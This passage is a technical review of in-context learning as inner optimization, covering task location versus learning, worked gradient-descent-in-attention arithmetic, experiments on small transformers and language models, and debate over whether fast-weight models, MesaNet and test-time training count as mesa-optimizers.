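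Learning doesn't begin at any particular point in this sequence. One commenter compared its two ends to warm and hot water rather than water and ice.

Demski thought a model's place on the spectrum mattered for safety. Training limits the behavior of a model that only recognizes familiar patterns, but a model that picks up new ones might become good at something its developers never tested. Another commenter warned against taking much comfort from that limit, because developers who misunderstand what a model learned in training may underestimate what it can do with familiar patterns.

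### Task location and task learning

Demski also discussed the difference between task location and task learning. Task location means recognizing which familiar task the context presents, and task learning means acquiring one that training did not cover. When GPT-3 is given a few solved sums and solves another, it is probably recognizing arithmetic it learned during training rather than learning arithmetic from the examples.

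A model that only locates tasks from its training can give a different answer from one that can learn a new task. Suppose a model trains on only two tasks, multiplying by 1 and multiplying by 3, with a little random noise in the answers. It is then given a context where 1 gives 5 and 2 gives 10, and has to predict the answer for 4. A model that only locates tasks will choose tripling, the closer of the two, and answer 12. More examples will increase the probability it assigns to tripling without making its answer more accurate. A model that can fit any multiplier will answer 20.

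On the training tasks, however, the first model is more accurate. It can usually identify the exact multiplier from one noisy example, while the noise makes the more flexible model's estimate slightly off.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when training uses a fixed set of tasks, the best possible solution treats every context as one of those tasks, or as a mixture of the plausible ones. Perfect training would therefore produce a model that only locates tasks from that set. If real models do more than this, training must have stopped short of the best solution, perhaps because a general method is easier to find than an exact list of tasks.

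*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. It assumes that training text is a mixture of hidden tasks and proves that, under mild conditions, a model can pick up these tasks efficiently from examples in its context. In this analysis, the model is identifying a task more than learning it. That conclusion depends largely on the assumption that the tasks in the context belong to the same mixture as those in training.

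### Experiments that try to separate them

One method is to give a model examples with wrong labels. Its accuracy should fall sharply if it learns the task from the examples, and less if they only help it recognize a familiar task. Rød and colleagues cite earlier work in which random labels often reduced language models' accuracy only modestly on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Those examples may have helped mainly by showing the format and the possible answers.

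*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports the opposite for a transformer on an artificial classification task. Shuffling the labels reduced its accuracy from 78.3% to 49.6%, about the same as guessing, while reordering the examples made almost no difference. This model therefore depended on which label went with which input. The contrast suggests that the balance between location and learning depends on the task and the training.

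Researchers can also vary the training tasks. According to Rød and colleagues, Raventós and colleagues showed in 2023 that the diversity of these tasks can change what kind of in-context learner emerges. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions and used a measure of diversity that didn't depend only on the number of tasks. With low diversity, the models could learn in context only within the range of tasks used in training. Above a certain level of diversity, they switched to a solution that worked for all the linear functions under study. The researchers saw similar switches with nonlinear functions.

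A third approach is to invent tasks that a model can't have memorized. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes a small transformer trained on facts about groups, which are sets with an operation that obeys certain rules, such as the hours on a clock with addition. The meanings of the symbols change with every sequence, so the model has to work them out from earlier facts in the same sequence. Its accuracy rose as it saw more of these facts, and it needed more of them for larger groups.

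The model was nearly perfect on groups of eight elements that its training had left out. It also did well on semigroups, which satisfy only some of the rules for groups, but less well on quasigroups, which satisfy different ones. Its accuracy collapsed on magmas, which need not obey any rule beyond combining two elements to give a third. At least part of this failure was unavoidable for any learner, because the known results in an arbitrary magma may give no information about a missing one.

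*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of familiar mathematics and tests whether language models can infer the new rules from examples. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 7 billion weights, rose from 19.0% with no examples to 29.1% with 8 and 34.7% with 64. The version with 1.5 billion weights improved only from 17.4% to 19.4%. A 7-billion-weight version specialized in mathematics rose from 19.6% to 25.3% with 8 examples, then fell to 20.4% with 64. So a model can benefit from a few examples of an unfamiliar rule but not improve further with more.

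de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran one of the largest tests of this kind, with 1.89 million predictions from each of four language models. The study uses a strict definition based on a standard theory of machine learning. A learner that has learned a task must, with high probability, keep its error below a certain level, even if new cases come from a different distribution than the examples did.

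The nine tasks included deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an even number of 0s, and whether a list of moves led out of a maze. De Wynter generated the data artificially and used symbols with little connection to ordinary language. Each prompt contained up to 100 examples, and the test cases ranged from very similar to these examples to very different.

More examples generally helped, and average accuracy peaked with 50 to 100 of them. Replacing the instructions with random words hurt accuracy when there were few examples, but with enough examples the models did about as well as with meaningful instructions. This supports the idea that they were getting information about the task from the examples.

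However, on the eight tasks with yes-or-no answers, the best average accuracy ranged from 94% on finding a pattern in a string to 61% on checking whether one string was another in reverse. On the ninth task, calculating the final balance in a vending machine, it was only 16%. Accuracy also fell as the test cases became less like the examples, over three times as steeply with prompts for step-by-step reasoning as with prompts containing only examples.

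de Wynter concluded that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's models are much more capable. The study also excluded models trained to reason at length before answering, which de Wynter expected to do better, though still unevenly. Its numbers are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but its method of moving the test cases gradually away from the examples remains useful.

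*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorizing the training text but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. This fits the algebra results, where the model handled new groups well but not every new kind of structure.

### Three definitions of learning

Researchers could require a learner to depend on its history, to improve with experience, or to improve on tasks outside its training. Each requirement is stricter than the one before.

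| System | Depends on history | Improves with experience | Improves on tasks outside training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong network that remembers one image | Yes | Not after the second image | No |
| Two-row bandit table | Yes | Yes | No |
| RL² maze network | Yes | Yes | In larger mazes, less reliably |
| Algebra transformer | Yes | Yes | On new groups, but not on magmas |

**Dependence on history** is the easiest criterion to test, since a researcher only has to change the history and see whether the behavior changes. But it also includes systems that get worse. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that replacing some examples in prompts with altered but still correct versions consistently reduced models' accuracy at classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy sometimes fell below what the models achieved with no examples. The models were clearly responding to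 their context, but few people would call the result learning.

**Improvement with experience** excludes such cases and corresponds to inner adaptation. In the mathematical model from *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), a longer context at test time can only reduce error. But real contexts may mix tasks or contain misleading examples, so whether a system improves can depend on which history the researcher chooses.

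A model's performance can also improve without the model learning more about the function it is meant to predict. When Rød and colleagues gave one of their models very few examples of a quadratic function, adding a few examples of an unrelated linear function sometimes reduced its error. They suspect that the extra examples pushed the model towards quadratics with smaller coefficients, which happened to give better predictions.

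A more basic objection is that the two-row table also meets the definition. People who think learning requires a general method will want a stricter one, but those who mainly want to know whether a deployed model will get better at its job over the course of a day may not care how it improves.

**Improvement on tasks outside training** excludes the table, comes closest to what Demski meant by learning how to learn, and is the most relevant to the worry that a model could acquire abilities its developers never tested. But it is hard to decide which tasks count as outside training. The RL² network's test mazes were new, but most came from the same random process as its training mazes. The larger mazes were a tougher test, and in them the network's second successful route was at most as long as its first in 71.4% of cases, compared with 91.7% in small mazes.

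If the requirement is too strict, even ordinary learning algorithms will fail it. De Wynter also tested standard methods such as decision trees, which learn in the usual computer science sense. On every task de Wynter tried them on except the one about counting 0s, they too became less accurate when the test cases differed from the examples. A useful definition therefore has to specify how far the new tasks are from the training tasks and what they have in common. Researchers can do this for mazes and algebra, but it is much harder for a commercial language model whose training data they cannot inspect.

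## In-context learning as gradient descent

One well-studied explanation of in-context learning is that a transformer runs gradient descent in its activations, with each layer further reducing the error on the examples. A few lines of arithmetic show how this could work for a simplified transformer learning a simple function.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict the output for a new input, called the query, which is 3. Both pairs fit the rule "double the input", so the right answer is 6.

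An ordinary learner could predict *w* times the input and adjust *w* by gradient descent. If the loss is half the summed squared error, it is:

L(w) = ½ Σ (y_i − w x_i)²

Here x_i and y_i are the input and output of example *i*, and Σ means a sum over the examples. The slope of this loss is −Σ (y_i − w x_i) x_i, so one step with learning rate η gives:

new w = w + η Σ (y_i − w x_i) x_i

If *w* starts at 0, the errors are simply the outputs y_i, and the new *w* is η Σ y_i x_i. Multiplying it by the query gives the prediction:

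prediction = η Σ y_i x_i x_query

With η = 0.1, *w* becomes 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1 and the prediction is 3.

The formula for the prediction doesn't contain *w*. A system can get the same result by multiplying each example's output by x_i × x_query and adding up the products. An attention layer does something very similar. It computes a key and a value from each token in the context, and a query from the current token. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values, weighting each by its score.

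Standard attention also passes the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. Linear attention leaves this out. Suppose each example's token holds both x_i and y_i, and the layer's weights select x_i as the key, y_i as the value and x_query as the query. If the weights also multiply the result by 0.1, the layer's output is:

0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

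This is exactly the prediction after one gradient step. If each input is a list of numbers, the simple product becomes the dot product x_i·x_query, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

The layer can do the same calculation for the examples as for the query. It then subtracts the new prediction for each example from that example's output, which leaves errors of 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. A second layer with the same weights applies the calculation to these errors and adds 0.1 × (1 × (1 × 3) + 2 × (2 × 3)) = 1.5 to the query's prediction. The prediction is now 4.5, the same as after two steps of gradient descent.

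| Layers | *w* after the same number of gradient steps | Errors left on the two examples | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). They average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so their layer divides the learning rate by the number of examples. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

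### Early experiments on small networks

Most direct tests of the idea are from 2022 to 2024. They used tiny networks or language models much weaker than today's, so they are now dated, though later work still builds on them.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear functions, with a new function for every context, and compared it with their hand-built layer. After they corrected for a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output, the two sets of weights looked the same, and averaging them did not increase the error. Both layers also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. This is strong evidence that the layers use the same method, because few of the methods that solve familiar problems will also make the same mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

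Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They closely matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to make faster progress.

In these experiments, each token held both an input and its output. When the researchers put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer network was only as accurate as one gradient step. It apparently used its first layer to copy each output next to its input. That layer needed softmax to learn the copying. But when each token already held a pair, a single softmax layer could not match a gradient step.

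These networks had also been trained on the same task they were tested on. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained networks to predict the next observation in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. In the simplest version, each sequence had its own random linear rule, which produced each observation from the one before, with a little noise added.

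The early layers learned to combine neighboring observations, which turned the sequence into a set of input–output pairs. Later layers behaved as if they were performing gradient-based learning on those pairs. The evidence for standard seven-layer transformers was less direct than for a single linear layer. Their error fell with longer contexts almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a theoretical algorithm, and probes predicted the next observation better from later layers than from earlier ones.

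The researchers also gave these networks linear regression problems, which had not been part of their training. Error fell as the number of examples grew, but the networks did worse than they could have. The proposed mechanism explains both results. In the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, a network that pairs all neighbors also treats x₂ as the correct output for y₁, so with ten examples it learns from nine false pairs as well as ten real ones. Adding a specially trained separator token between examples considerably reduced the error.

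Von Oswald and colleagues describe their networks as a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say more work is needed outside such controlled settings. They also designed a layer that solves the whole fitting problem at once. *MesaNet* (2025) develops this approach further.

### Plain gradient descent or something faster

Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction. If one input varies much more than another, the loss is steep in one direction and shallow in the other, so a learning rate small enough for the steep direction makes slow progress in the shallow one. Preconditioned gradient descent gives each direction its own learning rate.

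Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that one preconditioned step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on random linear regression problems with normally distributed inputs. For *n* examples and a variance of λ_i in direction *i*, the best step size is:

1 / [((n + 1)/n) λ_i + (1/n) Σ λ_k]

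The sum is over all directions. For example, if the variances are 4 and 1, the best step sizes with ten examples are about 0.20 and 0.63. With only two examples they drop to about 0.12 and 0.25, because a smaller sample is less reliable. Training stores these step sizes in the weights, so the layer doesn't have to compute them for each context.

The theorem describes the best weights for one layer. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues proved only that some points where the training loss is flat correspond to preconditioned gradient descent. These points need not give the lowest possible loss, though in experiments with three layers the loss there was close to zero.

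Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that ordinary deep transformers do something faster. A second-order method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the worked example, the exact solution is *w* = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i² = 10/5 = 2. The hard part for a network that mostly multiplies and adds is dividing by 5. A form of Newton's method starts with an estimate *m* of 1/5, repeatedly replaces it with 2*m* − 5*m*², and multiplies the result by 10 to get *w*. If *m* starts at 0.1, the predictions for the query are:

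| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. With Newton's method, the error falls from 1/2 of the correct answer to 1/4, 1/16 and then 1/256.

Fu and colleagues trained a new output stage for each layer of a transformer to see what the network would predict at that point. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three steps of Newton's method, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. Badly scaled inputs, which slow gradient descent a lot, barely slowed the transformer.

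The two accounts may be closer than they seem. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can approximate Newton's method and converge as quickly. In both accounts, the network refines an estimate layer by layer, and this matters more for inner optimization than which method it uses.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) concludes that earlier studies mostly found transformers using gradient descent. It attributes this to two facts: attention multiplies its inputs together, as a gradient step requires, and repeated multiplication and addition can replace division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) examines transformers that learn the exact formula instead.

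### Tests on language models

None of this shows that a language model uses gradient descent when it learns from a prompt. Dai and colleagues made that stronger claim in 2023, arguing that examples in the context affect a model much as fine-tuning on them would, so the context acts like a change to the model's weights.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that "gradient descent" here means something different from what it means in fine-tuning. In the small networks, the steps adjust a simple function, such as *w* times the input, that exists only in the activations. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of the whole model, and each layer's update depends on the layers after it. A forward pass can't work that way, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

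They also rechecked Dai and colleagues' measurements of whether examples in the context and fine-tuning change a model's activations in the same direction. A score of 1 means the directions are identical, but the original measure could give two random, unrelated changes a score of 0.25. With a corrected measure, the average over six datasets was only about 0.10. Models with random weights, which can't learn in context, often scored at least as high as trained ones.

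By a second measure, based on attention scores, trained models beat completely untrained ones on only three of five datasets. Deutch and colleagues then tried a form of gradient descent that updates each layer without using later ones. This raised the average on the corrected first measure to about 0.17, still low.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) separate the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent from the claim that ordinary language training produces such weights. They test the second claim mainly on the language model LLaMA-7B.

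One of their arguments is that the hand-built layer's weights don't resemble a real model's. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B to match the hand-built layer, over 99.99% of the numbers in the matrices that produce keys and queries would have to be zero, and the real figure is much lower. But von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that different weights can produce the same outputs, so a real model could do the same calculation without all those zeros.

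A harder objection to answer, also from Shen and colleagues, is that the hand-built layer is strictly correct for only one number of examples. It divides by the number of examples, but that divisor is built into its fixed weights.

Shen and colleagues' main argument is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. But when they gave LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten different orders, its predictions varied more than they did after fine-tuning with SGD or Adam, both of which can also be sensitive to order.

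This rules out an exact match with whole-batch gradient descent, but not every gradient-like process. Each token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first example's error doesn't depend on the second example. In the worked example, the order makes no difference after two of these attention layers, because both pairs fit the same line. But if the second pair were (2, 5), the prediction would be 5.70 in the original order and 5.64 in reverse.

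Shen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on a set of examples usually worked less well than putting the same examples in the prompt. With eight examples, the fine-tuned model classified 42% of news articles correctly, and it took 512 to reach 69%. They suggested that a prompt may help the model recognize a task it already knows. They could not test every small function that the model might be adjusting internally, and concluded that the link with gradient descent was still an open hypothesis.

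### What work from 2025 and 2026 has settled

Researchers now know that transformers can compute many things from a prompt besides linear regression by gradient descent. For example, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the idea to logistic regression, which predicts categories and uses a different loss.

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) trains transformers to output an estimate of *w* at each step, instead of only the prediction for the query. This makes the estimates much easier to read.

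It is much less clear whether language models usually learn this way. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B examples from six text classification tasks. They gave the same examples to two simple classifiers, logistic regression and k-nearest neighbors. Logistic regression represented learning by gradient descent, while k-nearest neighbors picks the most common label among the examples most similar to the new text.

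With ten examples, the language models and both classifiers got 88% or 89% of news topics right. On average, the language models' answers agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbor method's than with the other classifier's. But in judging whether movie reviews were positive or negative, the classifiers scored 72% and 73%, while the language models scored 90% to 93%. The gap was largest where the examples were less relevant, probably because the language models could rely on what they had learned in training.

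The small preference for nearest neighbors is weak evidence against gradient descent. After one step from *w* = 0, the gradient prediction is itself a sum of the example outputs weighted by their similarity to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues pointed this out and argued that the difference becomes clear only over several layers. The language models' advantage on movie reviews is the stronger result, because neither classifier explains it.

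Evidence from larger models also supports a different account, in which the model recognizes a familiar task. According to Rød and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on attention heads that carry "function vectors", which are compact representations of a task. This finding fits task recognition at least as well as it fits adjusting a function step by step.

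*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages with exact rules. Models learned the languages better through fine-tuning than in context, and in-context results varied more across model sizes and families. Repeating examples made results worse in a prompt but not in fine-tuning.

However, repetition could also harm a model that does use gradient steps. If each pair in the worked example appears twice, the single layer happens to predict 6. If each appears three times, the layer overshoots and predicts 9.

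Small transformers can learn something very close to gradient descent on simple regression problems, and transformer weights exist that implement many other algorithms. The evidence does not support the broad claim that in-context learning in language models is gradient descent. A large model may still use gradient-like steps for some tasks, alongside similarity matching and task recognition.

### Whether such a layer is an inner optimizer

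If researchers found the layers of the worked example inside a trained network, those layers would easily meet parts of the 2019 definition. The process would run inside the network, and Hubinger and colleagues count a learning algorithm as an optimizer even when it only improves one candidate step by step.

The candidate here is *w*, but the network doesn't have to store it in any activation. It stores only the predictions and the remaining errors. The loss falls from 10 to 2.5 and then to 0.625 over two layers, but the network doesn't store that either. It is therefore doubtful that the network represents its objective explicitly.

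Critics of the label "mesa-optimizer" distinguish a program that can find the slope of any function from one that calculates a fixed formula that happens to give the slope of a particular function. Standard training software can find the slope of almost any loss a developer gives it. The attention layer only multiplies errors by inputs and adds the results, which gives the slope of squared error.

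The difference matters if someone wants the layer to minimize absolute error instead. With absolute error, the slope depends on the sign of each error but not its size. The first step in the worked example would then take *w* to 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 and the prediction to 0.9. The original attention layer is not retargetable, because it has no separate part that specifies "squared error" and that someone could change while leaving the rest alone. Someone could build a similar layer for absolute error, but it would contain another fixed formula.

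The critics argue that without this requirement, calling something an optimizer is almost uninformative, because any program maximizes some function, as the bottle cap does. They accept that the layer carries out "gradient descent on squared error" if the phrase names a single fixed procedure, but they deny that the layer contains a general gradient descent method that it applies to squared error.

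*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) shows mathematically that the output of a softmax attention layer equals the prediction of a suitable reference model after one gradient step. If researchers can choose the reference model to fit the layer, they can't tell from the match alone whether the network has learned to optimize anything.

One reply is that the retargetability requirement excludes too much. Programmers who fit a line by gradient descent often hard-code the gradient of squared error. Their code can't switch to another loss either, but most people would say it optimizes.

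If the context contains (1, 5) and (2, 10) instead, the same weights move the prediction towards five times the query. The examples therefore determine which line the prediction moves towards, but they can't change how fit is measured.

It is also unclear how much of a circuit can change before it counts as a new one. A prompt might switch a network between minimizing squared error, absolute error and the largest single error, or a researcher might get the same effect by changing one weight. Both look like retargeting, but replacing half the weights looks more like building a new optimizer.

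Counting the changes doesn't settle this, because the count can differ between networks that do the same calculation. A network that runs one layer five times might need one change, while a network with five separate copies of the layer would need five. One response is that there may be no clear cutoff, as with other terms in AI safety such as "agent".

Recent theory shows that a transformer can be retargetable in principle. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* that, for any smooth function *f*, some attention layer can closely reproduce *f* applied to the prediction error. If *f* leaves the error unchanged, the output can be used in a gradient step for squared error, and if *f* turns most errors into roughly 1 or −1, the step approximates one for absolute error. Each choice of *f* may need its own layer, but Hu and colleagues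 also describe transformers whose weights stay fixed while the prompt specifies the algorithm.

*DeepThink* (2026) notes that the prompts select from only a finite set of algorithms, and that the transformer only approximates them. The proofs also use weights that the researchers constructed, so they don't show that training produces such a network.

Programmability may also be the wrong kind of retargetability. A computer can run an optimizer for almost any objective, but people don't usually call it an optimizer before someone installs the program. If the prompt supplies the whole algorithm, the transformer has the same role as the computer. To show that training created an inner optimizer, researchers would need to find that the network already contained the method and the prompt supplied only the objective.

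*Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) presents a test that comes closer to this. It checks whether a transformer's preferred way of fitting data changes with the kind of data when the prompt format stays the same. For instance, some of the data suit solutions that ignore most inputs, and some suit solutions that outliers barely affect. The test also checks whether editing the activations can change the preference without making the answers much worse. Success would suggest that the network has a selectable solver, but the researchers would still have to show that the edit changed the objective and not the whole method.

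Some people in the debate care less about whether a network counts as an optimizer than about what it optimizes. A network that minimizes squared error on a few number pairs is harmless, as are most optimizers of simple functions. They worry about an inner optimizer that chooses actions for their consequences in the world. But a definition that required a dangerous goal of that kind would exclude ordinary gradient descent on a network's weights, the standard example of an optimizer.

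## Where outer training ends and inner adaptation begins

The phrase "without gradient updates", often used to describe in-context learning, doesn't reliably separate what a finished model does from what training did to it. The attention layers in the previous section take gradient steps although their weights never change, and other models change some of their weights during use without computing a gradient.

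*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a model of the second kind. Calculating full gradients while reading a prompt would take a lot of compute, so the model uses a formula to work out the change to certain weights from stored activations. It applies the change before it starts to answer.

"Without weight updates" fits most language models better, but in some designs it is hard to say what counts as a weight. Four questions could each mark the line between outer training and inner adaptation:

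1. Does the change affect the weights or the state?
2. Did a programmer write the rule for the change, or did training produce it?
3. Whose objective does the change serve?
4. How long does it last?

For an ordinary chatbot, the answers mostly agree on where outer training ends and inner adaptation begins, but for other designs they are mixed. A chatbot's training permanently changes its weights, using a rule that programmers wrote, to reduce a loss that developers chose. Reading a prompt changes only the chatbot's state, using a rule that training produced, and the effect ends with the conversation.

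### Fast weights

Some recurrent networks, which Irie and Gershman call fast weight programmers, use part of their memory as a set of weights. These models contain a "slow" network, whose ordinary weights are learned in training and then stay fixed. As the model reads, the slow network writes to a second set of numbers, the fast weights, and the model multiplies its inputs by them.

In the simplest version, the slow network turns each token into a key and a value, multiplies the two and adds the product to the fast weights. The model reads from this memory by multiplying the fast weights by a query.

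The previous section's example had the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1. With a single fast weight that starts at 0, the first pair adds 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 and the second adds 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8. The fast weight is then 1, so the output for the query is 3.

The attention layer also produced 3, by comparing the query with both pairs and without storing *w*. The fast-weight model stores *w* and can then discard the pairs. Both do the same arithmetic, so whether "a weight changed" depends on how a programmer arranged the calculation.

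One way to separate outer training from inner adaptation is to reserve "weights" for the numbers set by training. Fast weights then count as state, because the model computes them anew for each text.

### MesaNet and its built-in solver

Adding up products is a crude way to learn because the sum keeps growing if the same pairs repeat, even past 2, the best value of *w* in the example. DeltaNet, another fast-weight model, instead multiplies each key by the remaining error, so its corrections shrink as the fit improves.

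*MesaNet* goes further. At every token, each of its special layers finds the fast weights that best fit everything it has read so far. "Best" means the smallest total squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With one fast weight and a penalty strength λ, the solution is:

w = Σ (value × key) / (Σ key² + λ)

The layer only has to keep the two sums, which are 10 and 5 after the two pairs. The table shows each method's prediction for the query as the pairs repeat, with λ set to 0.1. The correct answer is 6.

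| Method | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each product | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Correct each error (DeltaNet) | 2.76 | 4.25 | 5.06 |
| Solve for the best fit (MesaNet) | 5.88 | 5.94 | 5.96 |

In a real MesaNet, the sums are large grids of numbers, so the division becomes a set of simultaneous equations. The layer solves them with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a candidate solution step by step. The main experiments used 30 steps. Stopping the solver as soon as its error was small enough reduced the average to about 9 steps, and the model predicted text equally well. With no steps, the layer reduces to a form of linear attention.

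People designed this solver and chose squared error, but training determines the problem it solves by setting the slow weights. These weights determine what becomes a key, what becomes a value and how quickly old examples lose influence. For instance, one part of a layer might learn to pair each word with the next, and another to pair countries with their capitals.

*MesaNet* relates this to the 2019 definition by noting that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. The answer to the second question is therefore mixed. The layer is an optimizer by design, like TreeQN, but part of its objective comes from training, and Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly about where an inner objective comes from. Training can't give the layer just any objective, because the layer always fits values to keys by least squares.

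### Training that continues during use

Test-time training keeps training part of the model itself, not just a special memory, while someone is using it. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) apply it to a transformer whose attention reaches back only about 8,000 tokens, so information from anything earlier has to be stored in the weights.

The model reads about 1,000 tokens at a time, predicting each one from those before it. After each chunk, it takes a gradient step to reduce its errors. The step changes only the feedforward layers (the layers between the attention layers) in the last quarter of the network. Each of these has a fixed partner layer, which protects what the model learned in ordinary training. If the model writes a long answer, it also trains on its own text.

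In a simplified version that updates after every token, the rule during use is:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η × (slope of ℓ_t at W_{t−1})

Here ℓ_t is the loss on token *t*, and η is the learning rate. Before deployment, outer training chooses the starting weights:

W_0\* = argmin over W_0 of the average of ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

The second line scores each prediction with the weights produced by the earlier updates. Ordinary training would use W_0 for every prediction, so it would find weights that work well when left unchanged. In a small experiment with no attention layers, updating during use barely helped a model with ordinary starting weights. When the starting weights were chosen to suit these updates, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

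The method applies an update rule written by programmers to weights that training has prepared for it. Training and the updates have the same objective, predicting the next token. In tests on models with 3 billion weights, the method used longer contexts as effectively as full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times faster than full attention at 128,000 tokens.

Many other forms of test-time training give each layer its own objective, usually to predict values from keys. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models depend on that objective. They retrained several models with the inner update reversed, so that each step made the fit worse. A language model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, improved slightly from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%.

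The fast-weight example shows how this is possible. Reversing the rule means subtracting each product instead of adding it. If training then changes the slow weights so that they produce values of −2 and −4 instead of 2 and 4, the fast weight still ends up at 1.

Liu and colleagues also gave already trained models extra inner steps at run time. The inner loss fell, as designed, but performance on the actual task got worse. In these models, an objective written in the code is a poor guide to what the update contributes. This evidence doesn't extend to the method of Tandon and colleagues, in which the inner objective is the task itself.

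### The four questions applied to six systems

The last row of the table describes an imaginary spelling corrector that a company retrains every minute on its users' latest corrections. "Outer objective" means what the model was scored on during training.

| System | What changes | Who wrote the rule | Whose objective it serves | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Activations in its memory | Training | Outer objective | Until someone resets the memory |
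| Transformer reading its context | Activations and text | Training | Outer objective, applied to the user's request | Until the text leaves the context |
| Agent that keeps notes | Text in files | Training, plus the developer's instructions | The user's task, if the agent works as intended | Until someone deletes the notes |
| Model with fast weights | Temporary weights | Programmers wrote the formula, and training decides what it stores | Outer objective, whatever the formula appears to minimize | Usually until the text ends |
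| Test-time training | Some of the ordinary weights | Programmers, though training may choose the starting weights | Outer objective | Usually until the context is gone |
| Model retrained every minute | Ordinary weights | Programmers | Outer objective | Until later training overwrites it |

Test-time training is like the spelling corrector on the first question, because both change ordinary weights. It is like the transformer on the last question, because its effect usually disappears with the context. Suppose the company gave each customer a separate copy of the corrector and deleted it when the customer logged out. The corrector would then be doing test-time training, even though its update rule would be the same. How long a change lasts can therefore depend on the operator rather than the model.

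An agent's notes are the opposite case. They leave the weights alone but can outlast anything that test-time training adds to them.

The question about objectives distinguishes least between these systems. The answer is the same in nearly every row because outer training selects most of the rules for how well they serve the outer objective. The question would be more informative about a system that had acquired a different objective.

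Which question matters most depends on why someone wants to separate outer training from inner adaptation. The second matters most for deciding whether a system is an inner optimizer in the 2019 sense, because training has to have found the optimization process. A recurrent network that learned its own way to play bandits is a candidate, but MesaNet's solver isn't. A safety tester would care more about the first and last questions. The spelling corrector's weights change within a minute of testers approving it, so users don't get the weights that were tested. Tests of a note-keeping agent's weights stay valid for longer, but they don't cover its notes.

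Strictly speaking, inner adaptation requires the weights to stay fixed. Test-time training updates the weights, so it falls just outside the definition, even though it serves the same purpose for the user as a long context.

### Levels instead of a line

*Nested Learning* treats a model and its training algorithm as one system of nested learning processes, ranked by how often they update, and so rejects the idea of a single boundary. The imaginary spelling corrector would have at least two levels, since its activations change with every word and its weights change once a minute. In an ordinary transformer after training, the two levels' update rates are as far apart as possible, because attention responds to every token and the feedforward weights never change.

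The optimizer can have levels too. Many training algorithms use momentum, a running total of past slopes that makes the weights continue to move in a direction that has been working. *Nested Learning* shows that this total can be written as a small memory that learns by gradient descent, with the slopes as its data. Ordinary training with momentum then has two levels before the model reads any prompt.

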